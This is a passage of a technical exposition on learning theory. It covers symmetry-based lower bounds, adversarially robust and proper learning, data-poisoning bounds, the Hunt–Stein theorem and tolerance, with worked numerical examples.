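Label symmetry is a stronger condition when there are many labels, because the learner must respect every permutation of them. In *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, Huang and Li (2025) prove a lower bound from this condition alone. The learner's task is to add several random numbers modulo k, so there are k equally likely labels.

Suppose K of the k labels do not appear in the training sample. Permuting those K labels leaves the sample unchanged, so a symmetric learner must give each of them the same probability on any test input. If the correct label is one of them, the learner is right with probability at most 1/K. Its expected error rate is therefore at least (K − 1)/k. With m examples, each label is missing with probability (1 − 1/k)^m, so the error rate averages at least

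(1 − 1/k)^m − 1/k.

For 100 labels, this is about 36% after 100 examples and 4% after 300. Huang and Li show that for large k, a symmetric learner needs at least (k − 1)(ln(1/ε) − 1) examples to reliably reach an error rate of ε. They note that a learner with the rule built in needs essentially no data. The bound is close to the best possible, because fitting the training data perfectly with a two-layer network of fixed width and sine activations takes a number of examples proportional to k, up to logarithmic factors.

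With k = 2, one example leaves at most one label unseen, so the bound drops to zero, which is consistent with the learner that needs only one example. For larger k, the bound also holds for robust risk under both definitions, provided the adversary may leave an input unchanged, because an ordinary error is then also a robust error. But the bound comes from the difficulty of matching classes to labels, not from perturbations.

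### A limited adversary

György and colleagues study correctness on all inputs, not small perturbations. They note that exact learning would prevent adversarial examples, but they consider most research on such examples, which has sought smooth predictors, not directly relevant to their problem. Gourdeau and colleagues observe that a class that can be learned exactly can also be learned robustly in the true-label sense. But robustness does not require exact learning, because a classifier that is wrong on a few strings can still have a tiny robust risk against a weak adversary.

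The symmetry argument nevertheless extends to a limited adversary under true-label robustness. The following version was derived for this comparison and is not a published theorem. It needs one transformation g under which the learner is symmetric, and two further conditions:

- The input distribution is the same after applying g.
- The perturbation sets respect g, so that U(gx) consists of the points gz with z in U(x).

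Let p be the probability that h and gh disagree at a random input x, and q the probability that they disagree somewhere in U(x).

1. A classifier f makes an error on the target h somewhere in U(x) exactly when gf makes an error on gh somewhere in U(gx). Since x and gx have the same distribution, the robust risk of f on h equals that of gf on gh.
2. Trained on data from gh, a symmetric learner returns gf as often as it returns f on data from h. Its expected robust risk is therefore the same for both targets.
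3. The two-target argument shows that the two expected risks add up to at least q(1 − p)^m. The expected robust risk on h itself is therefore at least

q(1 − p)^m / 2.

Reordering the bits of two strings in the same way doesn't change the number of places in which they differ, so a budget of bit flips always respects variable symmetry. For "left is at least right" with n = 100, let g swap the lowest bits of the two numbers. With a budget of 25 flips, p and q are then the same as in the earlier calculation for this example. The bound of 0.27, which applied there to one of two targets, holds on this target for every learner with variable symmetry.

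Using more than two targets improves the bound. Swapping or not swapping the left and right bits in each of the five lowest places gives 32 versions of the target. These versions can disagree on an input only if its two numbers agree in the top 45 places, so with probability 0.97 they all give the same labels on a sample of a trillion inputs. In 44% of inputs, the two numbers differ in at most 24 places. For any two versions, an adversary with 25 flips can move such a test input x to a point where they disagree, so any classifier the learner returns can be right throughout U(x) for at most one version. A learner with variable symmetry has the same expected risk on all 32 versions, so that risk is at least 0.41.

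These figures depend on a large radius. The two-target bound falls to 0.05 with 20 flips and is below 0.002 with 15. Other targets need a somewhat smaller radius. For example, if the target is a conjunction of 40 of the 100 bits, one can swap those bits with 40 others. The earlier calculation for two conjunctions then gives an expected robust risk of about 0.40 on the given conjunction against 20 flips, with a billion examples.

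A large q does not make the bound useful if p is also large. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes that, for every string, any two parity functions disagree either on that string or on one that differs from it in a single bit, so q = 1. But under the uniform distribution they also disagree on half of all strings, and the bound halves with each new example. A learner with variable symmetry can in fact learn parities by solving the linear equations that the examples provide and choosing at random when there are several solutions. Slightly more than n examples are usually enough to identify the target.

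### Small perturbations and special distributions

For a suitable distribution, a single bit flip is enough to make a symmetric learner fail on a single task. In the dictator example, the first two bits of every input are equal, so swapping them preserves the distribution. A learner with variable symmetry therefore has an expected robust risk of at least 1/2 on the first dictator at every sample size. If ten bits are always equal, the classifier can be correct on all of U(x) for at most one of the ten dictators, and the bound rises to 0.9.

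Whether this counts against the learner depends on the definition of robustness. One learner with variable symmetry finds all the bits that match the label in every training example and takes a majority vote among them. With enough data, it returns the majority of the ten equal bits. That classifier keeps the original label after any single flip, so its fixed-label robust risk is 0. The target has a fixed-label risk of 1, because flipping the first bit changes its answer. Under true-label robustness, the target has risk 0 and the majority vote has risk 1, because the learner misses a distinction that it could not have learned from any training example.

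More generally, the extension relies on the true-label definition. In the realizable fixed-label case, it gives only a weak bound, for the same reason that the two-target argument does without symmetry.

*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* also proves a limit for learners that can ask for the label of any string within λ flips of a training input. If the adversary can flip more than λ bits, no such learner can robustly learn monotone conjunctions on every distribution. The proof picks the target at random from two conjunctions that output 0 on every string within λ flips of the all-zeros string, and it doesn't assume that the learner is symmetric.

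For a learner that treats all variables alike, failure can again be shown on a specific target. Suppose the only input is the all-zeros string of 100 bits, the target is the conjunction of the first two bits, and the adversary can flip two bits. A learner that can query only strings within one flip always receives the label 0. Within two flips, each of the 4,950 conjunctions of two bits equals 1 on exactly one string, and no two share the same string. A classifier can be correct throughout U(x) for at most one of them, so the symmetric learner's expected robust risk on the given target is at least 4949/4950. However, the distribution is so extreme that the training data contain no information about which bits matter.

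### Label symmetry and attacks on training data

No published theorem about test-time perturbations appears to assume label symmetry. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, assume it in a theorem about data poisoning, where the adversary changes the training sample but not the test input. Their task has k equally likely inputs and k labels, and each input has a different label. They require that if two labels are swapped throughout the training sample, the learner's probabilities of predicting them are swapped too. They do this to exclude a learner that ignores its data and always predicts the same label, since no change to the sample could affect it.

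For any such learner and any given test input, the adversary can reduce the probability of a correct answer to 1/k or less. This takes no more than 2N/k changed labels on average in a sample of N examples. The proof is short:

1. If the learner already predicts the correct label y with probability at most 1/k, the adversary does nothing.
2. Otherwise, some other label y′ has a probability below 1/k, because the probabilities add up to 1. The adversary swaps y and y′ throughout the sample.
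3. By symmetry, the learner now predicts y with the probability that y′ had before.

With 100 possible labels and 10,000 training examples, an adversary who changes the labels of about 200 examples reduces the chance of a correct answer to 1% or less. The theorem holds whatever the true matching of inputs to labels is. But with only two possible labels, the adversary would have to change the whole sample, so binary label symmetry is again too weak to be useful.

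Wang and colleagues also study a much stronger symmetry, in which swapping two labels at a single input swaps the predictions at that input. Such a learner can only guess on inputs it hasn't seen, even with just two labels. The transformed versions of any target then include every possible labelling, and the no-free-lunch proof no longer requires coin tosses. This gives a strong impossibility result for each target, but only for learners that memorise without generalising.

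Both tasks support the conjecture in the paper's title, which is that if the most efficient learner needs m clean examples to predict a given test input accurately, no defence can tolerate more than about N/m poisoned examples in a sample of N. In the first task, symmetric learners need a number of clean examples proportional to k, which matches the attack. The conjecture is about one test input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that it may overstate what an adversary can do to many inputs at once, because a single poisoned sample may not work against all of them. For example, swapping two labels in the first task targets only the two inputs with those labels, or 2% of the inputs when there are 100 labels.

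## When the symmetry assumption can be dropped

The poisoning theorem of Wang, Levine and Feizi needs label symmetry because it covers every matching of inputs to labels. The assumption could be dropped if the theorem were weakened to state only that each learner has some matching on which the attack works. This is because randomly transforming the data makes any learner symmetric without raising its worst-case risk.

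### Averaging over a group

Let A be any learner and G a finite group of transformations. As before, the symmetrised learner A* draws g uniformly at random from G, runs A on the transformed sample gD, and applies g⁻¹ to the classifier that A returns.

A* is symmetric. Given the sample kD, for any k in G, it runs A on gkD and applies g⁻¹ to the result. The element g′ = gk is uniformly distributed over G, just as g is. Since g⁻¹ = kg′⁻¹, the output is kg′⁻¹A(g′D), which has the same distribution as kA*(D).

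For the risk, let T be a task and gT the same task after g has acted on its inputs and labels. If the perturbation sets respect g, the classifier g⁻¹f makes an error somewhere in U(x) on T exactly when f makes an error somewhere in U(gx) on gT. Therefore

expected risk of A* on T = average over g in G of the expected risk of A on gT.

This holds for fixed-label and true-label robustness alike. It also holds if "probability that the risk exceeds ε" replaces "expected risk" on both sides.

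If a family of tasks contains gT whenever it contains T, the worst-case risk of A* over the family is at most that of A, because an average cannot exceed its largest term. So if any learner kept its risk below ε on the whole family, some symmetric learner would too. Therefore, if a theorem proves that every symmetric learner has a risk of at least ε on some task in the family, the same is true of all learners, and the symmetry assumption only shortens the proof.

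The symmetry assumption is needed for conclusions about a single named task T. A learner can have zero risk on T and high risk on the other transformed versions of T, so we can't infer its risk on T from the average. Without symmetry, the theorem of György and colleagues about a given target becomes a claim only about some transformed version of that target.

### Two targets with numbers

Suppose the inputs are bit strings whose first two bits agree with probability 0.99. The pairs 00 and 11 are equally likely, as are 01 and 10, and the remaining bits are fair coin tosses. The target function equals either the first bit or the second. The adversary can flip one bit, and the learner sees 100 examples.

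One learner returns the first dictator unless an example contradicts it, in which case it returns the second. This learner is always right if the target is the first dictator, but if the target is the second, it is wrong whenever the first two bits match within each of the 100 examples. This happens with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.366. Its true-label robust risk is then 1, because every input is at most one flip away from a string on which the dictators disagree.

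The symmetrised version tosses a coin. On heads, it swaps the first two bits in every training string, trains, and then undoes the swap in the resulting classifier. The table also shows a learner that ignores its data.

| Learner | Expected robust risk, first dictator | Expected robust risk, second dictator |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the first bit when unsure | 0 | 0.366 |
| The same, symmetrised | 0.183 | 0.183 |
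| Always copies the first bit | 0 | 1 |
| The same, symmetrised | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two-target argument shows that any learner's two risks add up to at least 0.366, so no learner can bring both below 0.183. The symmetrised learner in the second row has a risk of exactly 0.183 on both targets. The learner in the first row shows why a theorem specifically about the first dictator must assume symmetry.

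### What the argument needs

The learner must be allowed to randomize. Suppose the first two bits always agree, so that swapping them leaves every sample unchanged. A deterministic learner with variable symmetry must then return a classifier that gives the same answer on strings beginning 10 and 01. This classifier has a robust risk of 1 on both dictators (the functions that return the first bit and the second bit), whereas choosing one of the two bits at random gives an expected risk of 1/2.

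If the group only rearranges inputs, a deterministic learner can instead run on every transformed sample and take a majority vote of the resulting classifiers, as bagging does with random resamples of the data. The vote can be wrong at a point only if at least half of the classifiers are wrong there. Voting therefore at most doubles the average risk, and the dictators are an example where the risk can double.

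The symmetry assumption can be dropped only if the perturbation sets respect the group. Suppose again that the first two bits always agree, but that the adversary can flip only the first bit. Under fixed-label robustness, a learner that always returns the classifier copying the second bit has zero robust risk on both dictators. A learner with variable symmetry is as likely to return a classifier as the version with those two bits swapped, and the robust risks of the two classifiers sum to at least 1. Its expected robust risk is therefore at least 1/2, so in this case a theorem about symmetric learners does not extend to all learners.

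The input distribution need not be symmetric if the family of tasks also contains its transformed versions. A family that allows every distribution meets this condition. For a specific task, the distribution must be invariant, and Abbe and Boix-Adserà list this as a limitation of their results because real data rarely are. For example, reordering a photograph's pixels does not usually produce anything like a photograph. Flipping labels avoids this problem because it leaves the inputs unchanged.

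For a theorem about proper learners, the hypothesis class must be closed under the group. The class of thresholds on a line that output 1 from some point upwards is not closed under reflection, because reflecting such a threshold gives a classifier that outputs 1 up to some point. Symmetrising a proper learner under reflection therefore makes it improper. Reflecting the line and also flipping the labels gives a threshold again, except for the label of the endpoint, so the argument works under that combined symmetry.

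### The Hunt–Stein theorem

Statisticians have used the same idea since the 1940s. The Hunt–Stein theorem is about tests, possibly randomised, that decide between a hypothesis and an alternative, each of which is a set of probability distributions. Among tests that falsely reject the hypothesis with probability at most α, a best test maximises the lowest probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. *Global optimality under amenable symmetry constraints* (Orbanz, 2024) requires that the group be amenable and leave both sets of distributions unchanged, and that all the distributions have densities with respect to a common measure that the group also preserves. Under these conditions, if a best test exists, there is an equally good test that is invariant under the group, apart from exceptions of measure zero.

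Amenability matters for infinite groups, which may have no uniform distribution to draw g from. An amenable group contains larger and larger pieces that hardly change when a group element shifts them. Among the integers, for instance, the block from 1 to 1,000 keeps 99.9% of its members after a shift by one. Averaging over such pieces replaces averaging over the whole group. *A unified minimax result for restricted parameter spaces* (2012) gives shifts, rescalings and combinations of the two as examples of amenable groups. Finite groups are always amenable, so the condition holds for reordering or flipping a finite number of bits.

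Like the averaging argument, the theorem is about the worst case. For any one distribution, it guarantees only that the invariant test's probability of rejection lies between the original test's lowest and highest rejection probabilities on transformed versions of that distribution, so the original test may be better on the true distribution.

Luedtke, Chung and Sofrygin (2020), in *Adversarial Monte Carlo Meta-Learning of Optimal Prediction Procedures*, prove a version of this result for learners that predict a number. They compare learners by worst-case risk, the highest average risk over a set of priors, where a prior is a probability distribution over tasks. The lowest possible worst-case risk stays the same if learners must ignore the order of the examples and of the features, ignore shifts and rescalings of the features, and shift and rescale their predictions along with the outcomes.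 The proof requires the set of priors to be closed under most of these changes, and the set of permitted learners to be closed under the corresponding changes to the data. It also assumes a bounded signal-to-noise ratio and some smoothness. Luedtke and colleagues use the result to design learners, since they can limit the search for the best one to learners with these symmetries.

Predicted numbers can be averaged, whereas the average of the class labels 0 and 1 is not a label. *Learning Minimax Estimators via Online Learning* (2020) averages an estimator over a compact group, such as the rotations, and shows that this does not increase its worst-case risk. The averaged estimator needs no randomization.

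A related result in *Hierarchical Bayesian Estimation of Covariance Matrices* (2026) is that if an estimator uniquely minimises the average risk over all transformed versions of a parameter, that estimator is symmetric. It also has the lowest risk of any symmetric estimator at each version. A symmetric method therefore never has to accept higher risk on one version of a task to lower it on another.

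### Shuffling the examples

"Relabelling a sample" can also mean renumbering its examples, which is unrelated to label symmetry. A learner is order-invariant if its output does not depend on the order of the training examples. A network trained by stochastic gradient descent in a fixed order is usually not order-invariant, because the last examples can affect the weights differently from the first.

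The averaging argument also works here, with the m! reorderings of the sample as the group. Reordering independent examples changes neither their joint distribution nor the target, so every transformed task is the original task T, and the average in the formula is A's risk on T. Shuffling the sample before training therefore leaves any learner's expected risk unchanged on every task. It also makes the learner order-invariant, meaning that the distribution of its output doesn't depend on the order of the examples.

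Assuming order invariance therefore doesn't change the strength of a theorem about independent examples. This holds even for theorems about a specific, named task, if learners may use randomness. Nor does the assumption make it easier to name a hard task, because a learner that always returns the right answer for that task is already order-invariant.

Sorting the examples instead of shuffling them can harm a learner. Suppose the inputs are numbers, and a learner trains several classifiers on the first half of the sample and uses the second half to choose between them. If the sample is sorted first, the learner trains only on the smaller numbers. Shuffling can also do harm when the examples are not independent draws from one distribution. In a stream that drifts over time, the latest examples may be the most informative, and shuffling hides which ones they are.

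### Which learners are symmetric

György and colleagues require a perceptron's last-layer weights to start from a distribution symmetric about zero so that the perceptron has label symmetry. The reason is easiest to see in a network that computes a score v·φ(x) and predicts 1 when the score is positive. Here φ stands for all the earlier layers and v for the last-layer weights.

We can compare two training runs whose earlier layers start out the same. One run starts from the last-layer weights v with the original labels, and the other starts from −v with every label flipped.

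1. At the start, the two networks give opposite scores to every input.
2. If the loss function treats the two labels alike, the gradients for the earlier layers are equal in the two runs, and the gradients for the last layer are opposite.
3. After each step, the earlier layers are therefore still equal and the last layers still opposite, so the second run ends with the flipped classifier.

If v and −v are equally likely starting points, flipping the training labels flips the distribution of the final classifier. The argument fails if the loss penalises one kind of error more heavily, if the network predicts 1 only above some positive score, or if the last layer starts with a fixed bias towards one class. Practitioners make such choices when one class is rare or one kind of error does more harm.

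With more than two labels, the corresponding condition is that each output's starting weights are drawn independently from the same distribution. Huang and Li note that gradient descent with momentum, AdaGrad and Adam are then symmetric under every permutation of the labels. The 2025 lower bound for modular addition therefore applies to them, but it concerns ordinary accuracy without an adversary.

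Huang and Li prove that bound with an averaging argument. They replace the learner with a version that randomly permutes the labels before training and undoes the permutation afterwards, and the rest of the proof doesn't use symmetry. The same bound therefore holds for any learner on average over all rules of the form "add the numbers modulo k, then apply a fixed permutation to the result". Every learner has at least that error rate on at least one of these rules, and symmetry is needed only to conclude that plain addition is a rule with at least that error rate.

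Symmetries of the input depend on the first layer and the architecture. The table lists the ones Abbe and Boix-Adserà give for stochastic gradient descent.

| Network and starting weights | Symmetric under |
|---|---|
| Fully connected, first-layer weights independent and identically distributed | Reordering the input coordinates |
| The same, with a distribution symmetric about zero | Reordering and changing the signs of coordinates |
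| The same, with a Gaussian distribution | Rotations |
| Fully connected with Gaussian weights, plus skip connections that bypass layers | Reordering the input coordinates |
| Convolutional, with convolutions that wrap around at the edges | Shifting the input |
| Transformer without position information, weights independent and identically distributed | Reordering the tokens |

### Symmetry bounds before exact learning

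Ng used such symmetries to compare learners in a 2004 paper. According to Abbe and Boix-Adserà, he constructed a task in d dimensions for which a fully connected network trained by stochastic gradient descent needs on the order of d examples, while another algorithm needs a constant number. Later work widened the gap, with the fully connected network needing on the order of d² examples and a convolutional network trained by the same method needing a constant number. In both cases the difficulty comes from the learner's symmetry, since a learner without it needs only a constant number of examples.

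Abbe and Boix-Adserà then proved a bound on computation. They transform the target f by a random g and ask how well any single fixed function can correlate with the result. The highest possible average of the squared correlation is the alignment, C. It is small when the transformed versions of f have little in common. Suppose a symmetric network trains by noisy gradient descent for s steps, with step size η, noise level τ and gradients capped at length R. The probability that its squared error ends up more than ε below that of always answering 0 is at most

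ηR√(sC) / (2τ) + C/ε.

Suppose the target is the parity of 50 given bits out of 100. Reordering the bits can turn it into the parity of any other 50, so C is 1 divided by the number of ways to choose 50 bits from 100, or about 10^(−29). If ηR/τ is 1,000 and ε is 0.01, the network has less than a two-in-a-million chance of making that much progress in a trillion steps.

Without the symmetry assumption, we get an older kind of result. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, point out that the classical bounds for algorithms of this type show only that some parity is hard for each algorithm, and that parity may differ between algorithms. They add that any hardness result for a fixed target must restrict the algorithm.

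Restrictions other than symmetry can also be enough to prove that learning fails. Abbe and Boix-Adserà's bound is useless for the parity of all 100 bits. Reordering the bits leaves this parity unchanged and flipping their signs can at most reverse it, so the alignment is 1. Yet networks fail to learn this parity in experiments. Shoshani and Shamir prove such a failure for networks with one hidden layer of standard (ReLU) units and Gaussian starting weights, trained by noisy gradient descent on a linear loss. For almost all random weights, the gradient is exponentially small in the number of bits in the parity, so training is close to a random walk.

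Abbe and Boix-Adserà show that a two-layer network with different starting weights (0, 1 or −1) and a different type of unit can learn the full parity at least noticeably better than chance. This network also treats all bits and both signs alike, so symmetry cannot explain why it succeeds and the other network fails. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) finds a similar dependence on the starting weights for parities of almost all the bits.

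### What breaks the symmetry

The results for networks assume training from random weights, but many systems start from pretrained weights. These need not treat input positions alike, so variable symmetry generally fails. Label symmetry can still hold, because the comparison of two runs above makes no assumption about where the earlier layers came from. A pretrained network with a new, randomly initialised last layer therefore still has label symmetry on a two-label task. The argument no longer applies if the system reuses its old output layer, as a language model does when it answers in words. For example, a model that has learned what "spam" means may not reverse its predictions when someone swaps the words "spam" and "safe" in a few training examples.

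Labels can carry useful structure even without pretraining. In addition modulo 97, suppose a learner treats the labels as numbers and assumes that each label is c times the sum, for some unknown c. One example with a non-zero sum determines c, and the learner makes no further errors. A learner with full label symmetry still has an expected error rate of at least 98% after one example, because it cannot use arithmetic on the labels.

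Designers can also restore symmetry. In *Universal Algorithm-Implicit Learning*, Woerner, Oh and Baumgartner (2026) pretrained a transformer that classifies new inputs from a few labelled examples, without further training. For each task, the system randomly assigns each class a code from a learned dictionary, then translates its answers back into the original classes. This applies A*'s construction to labels. If all assignments are equally likely, the system has label symmetry no matter how biased its pretrained weights are. Woerner and colleagues chose this design so that the model could handle new sets of labels, including tasks with up to 20 times as many classes as it saw in training.

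A preference for certain targets breaks a symmetry only if the symmetry changes those targets. *On Symmetry and Initialization for Neural Networks* (2019) proves that a shallow network with suitable starting weights can learn any function that ignores the order of its input bits. A learner can favour all such functions and keep variable symmetry, because reordering the bits does not change them. Preferring the first dictator to the second would break variable symmetry, because swapping the first two bits turns one dictator into the other.

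György and colleagues suggest deliberately building in preferences by forcing the classifier to respect the task's known symmetries. This removes symmetries from the learner. For instance, a convolutional network is built to treat shifted copies of an image alike, so it can no longer treat all orderings of the pixels alike. But starting with the right preference does not guarantee success. They cite a transformer whose initial weights solved a logic problem exactly, until further training on examples of the same problem destroyed the solution.

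A slight preference weakens the bound for a named target only slightly. Suppose a learner's expected robust risk on the target h is lower by δ than its risk on the transformed target gh. The two-target argument still applies to the sum of the two risks, so the risk on h is at least

(q(1 − p)^m − δ) / 2,

where p and q are, as before, the probabilities that the two targets disagree at a random input and somewhere in its perturbation set. In the example with 100 training strings, let the learner choose the first dictator with probability 0.6 when the data do not decide. Its risk is then 0.146 on the first dictator and 0.220 on the second, compared with 0.183 on each for an unbiased learner. The bound for the first dictator reaches zero only when the learner chooses it every time the data leave the question open.

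## Learners that must output a hypothesis from the given class

A proper learner can process its training data in any way, symmetric or not, as long as it returns a member of the hypothesis class. Most training procedures are proper, because an engineer fixes a network architecture and training only chooses the weights. This restriction can make learning impossible in the presence of an adversary, even for a class of VC dimension 1, though it does little harm when there is no adversary.

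### Why the restriction costs little in ordinary classification

The standard proper learner is the empirical risk minimiser, which returns the hypothesis with the fewest errors on the training sample. If d is finite and the sample is large enough, every hypothesis in the class has a training error close to its true error, so the hypothesis with the lowest training error is nearly the best in the class.

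Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*, compare proper learners with the best learners of any kind in the realizable case. Empirical risk minimisation needs at most about log(1/ε) times as many examples as the best learner, and for some classes no proper learner avoids that factor. For half-spaces, the support vector machine, which picks the separating boundary farthest from the training points, is a proper learner that matches the best possible rate.

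A small example shows where the logarithm comes from. A class has 101 hypotheses on 101 points, and each hypothesis outputs 0 at a different point and 1 everywhere else. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over 100 of the points, all labelled 1. Only the hypothesis that outputs 0 at the remaining point makes no errors. To identify it with certainty, a proper learner has to see all 100 of the other points, which takes about 519 examples on average. An improper learner can return the constant 1 immediately. But if the proper learner guesses wrong, its error rate is only 1%.

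Robust errors can occur in far more patterns than ordinary errors. Whether a hypothesis makes an ordinary error on a labelled example depends only on its output there, so a class produces exactly as many error patterns on a set of labelled points as it produces labellings of them. A robust error depends on the outputs throughout the perturbation set, so two hypotheses can agree on every training input and still be robust at different ones. Montasser and colleagues use this to build, for any number of points, a class of VC dimension 1 whose members make robust errors on those points in every possible pattern.

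### Hypotheses with hidden errors

Their impossibility proof starts from a sample size m and 3m points, called centres, whose perturbation sets do not overlap. For every choice of m centres, the class contains one hypothesis that outputs 0 at a single point in each chosen centre's perturbation set and 1 everywhere else, including at all the centres. No two hypotheses output 0 at the same point.

If all labels are 1, every hypothesis classifies every centre correctly. But each hypothesis is robust on only 2m of the centres, because the adversary can move each of the hypothesis's m chosen centres to a private point that the hypothesis misclassifies.

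The VC dimension is at most 1. To label two points in all four ways, a class needs two different hypotheses that output 0 at the first point, one for each label of the second. In this class, no point gets a 0 from more than one hypothesis. The private points are essential because the VC dimension would be m if the hypotheses output 0 at the m chosen centres instead.

Each task in the proof uses 2m of the centres, equally likely and all labelled 1. The hypothesis whose private points lie near the other m centres has zero robust risk, so the task is realizable. To find that hypothesis, the learner has to work out which centres are missing:

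1. Choose the 2m centres at random and draw m examples. The sample contains at most m different centres.
2. At least half of the centres outside the sample belong to the task, and the learner has no information about which ones.
3. A proper learner must return a hypothesis that fails on m centres. Even if it avoids every centre in the sample, at least m/2 of those m belong to the task on average. Each has probability 1/(2m), so the expected robust risk is at least 1/4.
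4. As in the no-free-lunch proof, some task therefore gives this learner a robust risk above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

Here the learner has to guess which inputs occur instead of how they are labelled. Which task is hard again depends on the learner, but an RERM that breaks ties uniformly at random favours no hypothesis in advance. The same counting argument therefore applies to each task separately, so this RERM's expected robust risk is at least 1/4 on every task.

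### A case with three points

For m = 1, let the centres be 0, 10 and 20 on a line, and let the adversary move an input by up to 1. The hypothesis h₀ outputs 0 only at 0.5, h₁₀ only at 10.5, and h₂₀ only at 20.5. The table gives their robust risks.

| Inputs in the task (all labelled 1) | h₀ | h₁₀ | h₂₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 and 20 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 10 and 20 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

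If the learner's only example is 0, it can rule out h₀, but the other input may be 10 or 20, so it has to guess between h₁₀ and h₂₀. One possible rule is to return h₁₀ if the example is 20 and h₂₀ otherwise. A learner using this rule is always right on the first task, but its expected robust risk is 1/4 on the second and 1/2 on the third, so its average over the three tasks is 1/4.

The problem shrinks quickly with more data. With ten examples, the chance that they are all the same is 1 in 512, and the lowest possible average risk is about 0.0005. A class must have more centres to stay hard to learn at every sample size.

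### Combining the blocks

Montasser and colleagues therefore use infinitely many blocks of centres, one for each m. Each hypothesis outputs 0 at every centre outside its own block, so its robust risk is 1 on any other block's tasks. Otherwise, it would output 1 throughout the other blocks, and a proper learner could return it for their tasks.

The VC dimension is still at most 1. Each private point still gets a 0 from only one hypothesis, so any pair that the class could label in all four ways must be two centres. But two centres in the same block always get equal labels, and no hypothesis outputs 1 at two centres in different blocks.

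For every sample size m, block m contains a task on which the proper learner fails. As m grows, the hard task comes from a larger block, but the class and the perturbation sets stay the same. RERM succeeds on any one of these tasks once its sample includes every input that can occur, but no sample size is enough for all of them.

### An improper learner on the same class

A learner that always returns the constant 1 needs no data and has zero robust risk on all of these tasks. The same holds for every realizable task for this class when the perturbation sets are balls, as they are in the proof. Each hypothesis outputs 0 only at scattered points, so none outputs 0 throughout a ball, and a realizable task can have no examples labelled 0. The constant 1 is not in the class, so the tasks are hard only for proper learners.

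This improper learner was designed for one class. The general method of Montasser and colleagues trains RERM on several parts of the sample and takes a majority vote of the resulting hypotheses. In the three-point example, the majority vote of h₀, h₁₀ and h₂₀ is the constant 1, because at most one of the three is wrong at any point.

### When one hypothesis can replace a vote

For some classes, a member of the class can do the work of the vote. Bousquet and colleagues measure this with the projection number, the smallest whole number k ≥ 2 with the following property:

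*For any finite collection of hypotheses, with repeats allowed, some member of the class agrees with the majority wherever fewer than 1/k of the collection dissent.*

Thresholds on a line have projection number 2, because the majority vote of several thresholds is their median threshold. The three-point class has projection number 3. The majority vote of its three members is the constant 1, and each member disagrees with the vote at a different point, so a third of the voters dissent at each of these points. With k = 2, the member that replaces the vote would have to agree with it at all three points, and no member does. With k = 3, the replacement no longer has to agree with the vote at these points. For larger blocks, the projection number is the number of ways to choose m of the 3m centres, about 30 million when m = 10. For the combined class, it is infinite.

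Half-spaces are much better behaved, with a projection number of at most 4 in the plane. If no line separates the 1s from the 0s in a finite set of labelled points in the plane, then no line separates them in some subset of at most four points. Now take a majority vote over a collection of half-spaces, and consider the points where fewer than a quarter of the half-spaces disagree with the majority. For any four of these points, the half-spaces that disagree on at least one point make up less than the whole collection, so at least one half-space agrees with the majority on all four. Since a line can separate any four of the points as the majority labels them, a line can separate them all. Bousquet and colleagues use the term dual Helly number, after a theorem about intersections of convex sets, for the smallest k such that every inseparable set has an inseparable subset of at most k points.

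Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that a class with projection number k has a proper robust learner that needs on the order of

(k d log k + log(1/δ)) / ε

examples in the realizable case, whatever the perturbation sets. The earlier bound of Bousquet and colleagues had k² in place of k, multiplied the log(1/δ) term by k² as well, and applied only without an adversary.

The new learner runs RERM on many random subsamples and replaces the majority vote over the resulting hypotheses with the class member that the projection property supplies. When that member is wrong at some point, the definition guarantees only that at least 1/k of the hypotheses are wrong there, whereas a wrong majority vote means that at least half are. This weaker guarantee allows more errors and accounts for the extra factor of k log k.

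A small projection number k is sufficient for proper learning but not necessary. The block with m = 10 has a k of about 30 million, but it also has only about 30 million hypotheses, so a standard bound for finite classes shows that RERM needs at most (ln 30,045,015 + ln(1/δ))/ε examples. That is about 200 for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. For half-spaces, where k is small, requiring a proper learner is not a serious obstacle to learning from a reasonable amount of data, though computing time may be an obstacle.

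### Errors in very small regions

The hard class depends on errors at isolated points, and each centre needs a private point for every hypothesis that fails there. When m = 10, that is about 10 million points per centre. If the perturbation sets contain at most N points, the construction therefore works only for blocks of size at most proportional to log N.

Montasser and colleagues concluded that proper learners sometimes need a factor of log N more data, but left open whether that factor is always enough. A later lemma, which *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* uses, shows that it is, up to smaller logarithmic factors. The lemma shows that the patterns of robust errors have a VC dimension of at most about d log N, so RERM learns every class of finite VC dimension d when each perturbation set has at most N points.

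*On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (Raman, Subedi and Tewari, 2022) studies a definition that counts a classifier as robust at x if it is right on all but a fraction ρ of the perturbations of x. Proper learning can still fail under this definition, even at VC dimension 1. In the paper's construction, all hypotheses are wrong on a shared region that makes up exactly ρ of each perturbation set, and each hypothesis is also wrong on a tiny private region near its chosen centres. If ρ is 10%, the shared region already accounts for the full 10% of errors allowed, so any further error in the same perturbation set makes a hypothesis fail.

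This argument requires the sharp cutoff. Raman and colleagues show that if the loss instead rises gradually with the fraction of misclassified perturbations, minimising it on the training sample succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension. This goal is weaker, however, because a classifier with low loss of this kind may still misclassify at least one perturbation of every input.

### Competing against a stronger adversary

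Tolerance keeps the worst-case loss and relaxes the comparison. The adversary can move a test input by up to r, but the learner only has to do as well as the best hypothesis would against an adversary with the larger radius (1 + γ)r. Its classifier must satisfy

robust risk at radius r ≤ lowest robust risk in the class at radius (1 + γ)r, plus ε.

*Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* gives a simple learner for the realizable case, where some hypothesis has zero risk at the larger radius. The learner runs RERM with the larger radius to obtain a hypothesis h, then classifies each point z by the majority of h's outputs in the ball of radius γr around z. The final classifier usually lies outside the class, but it is only a smoothed version of one member, so the paper calls the learner "almost proper". In the three-point example, smoothing h₁₀ or h₂₀ gives the constant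 1, so the learner succeeds whichever one RERM returns.

The proof shows that smoothing removes every error too small for the training data to reveal:

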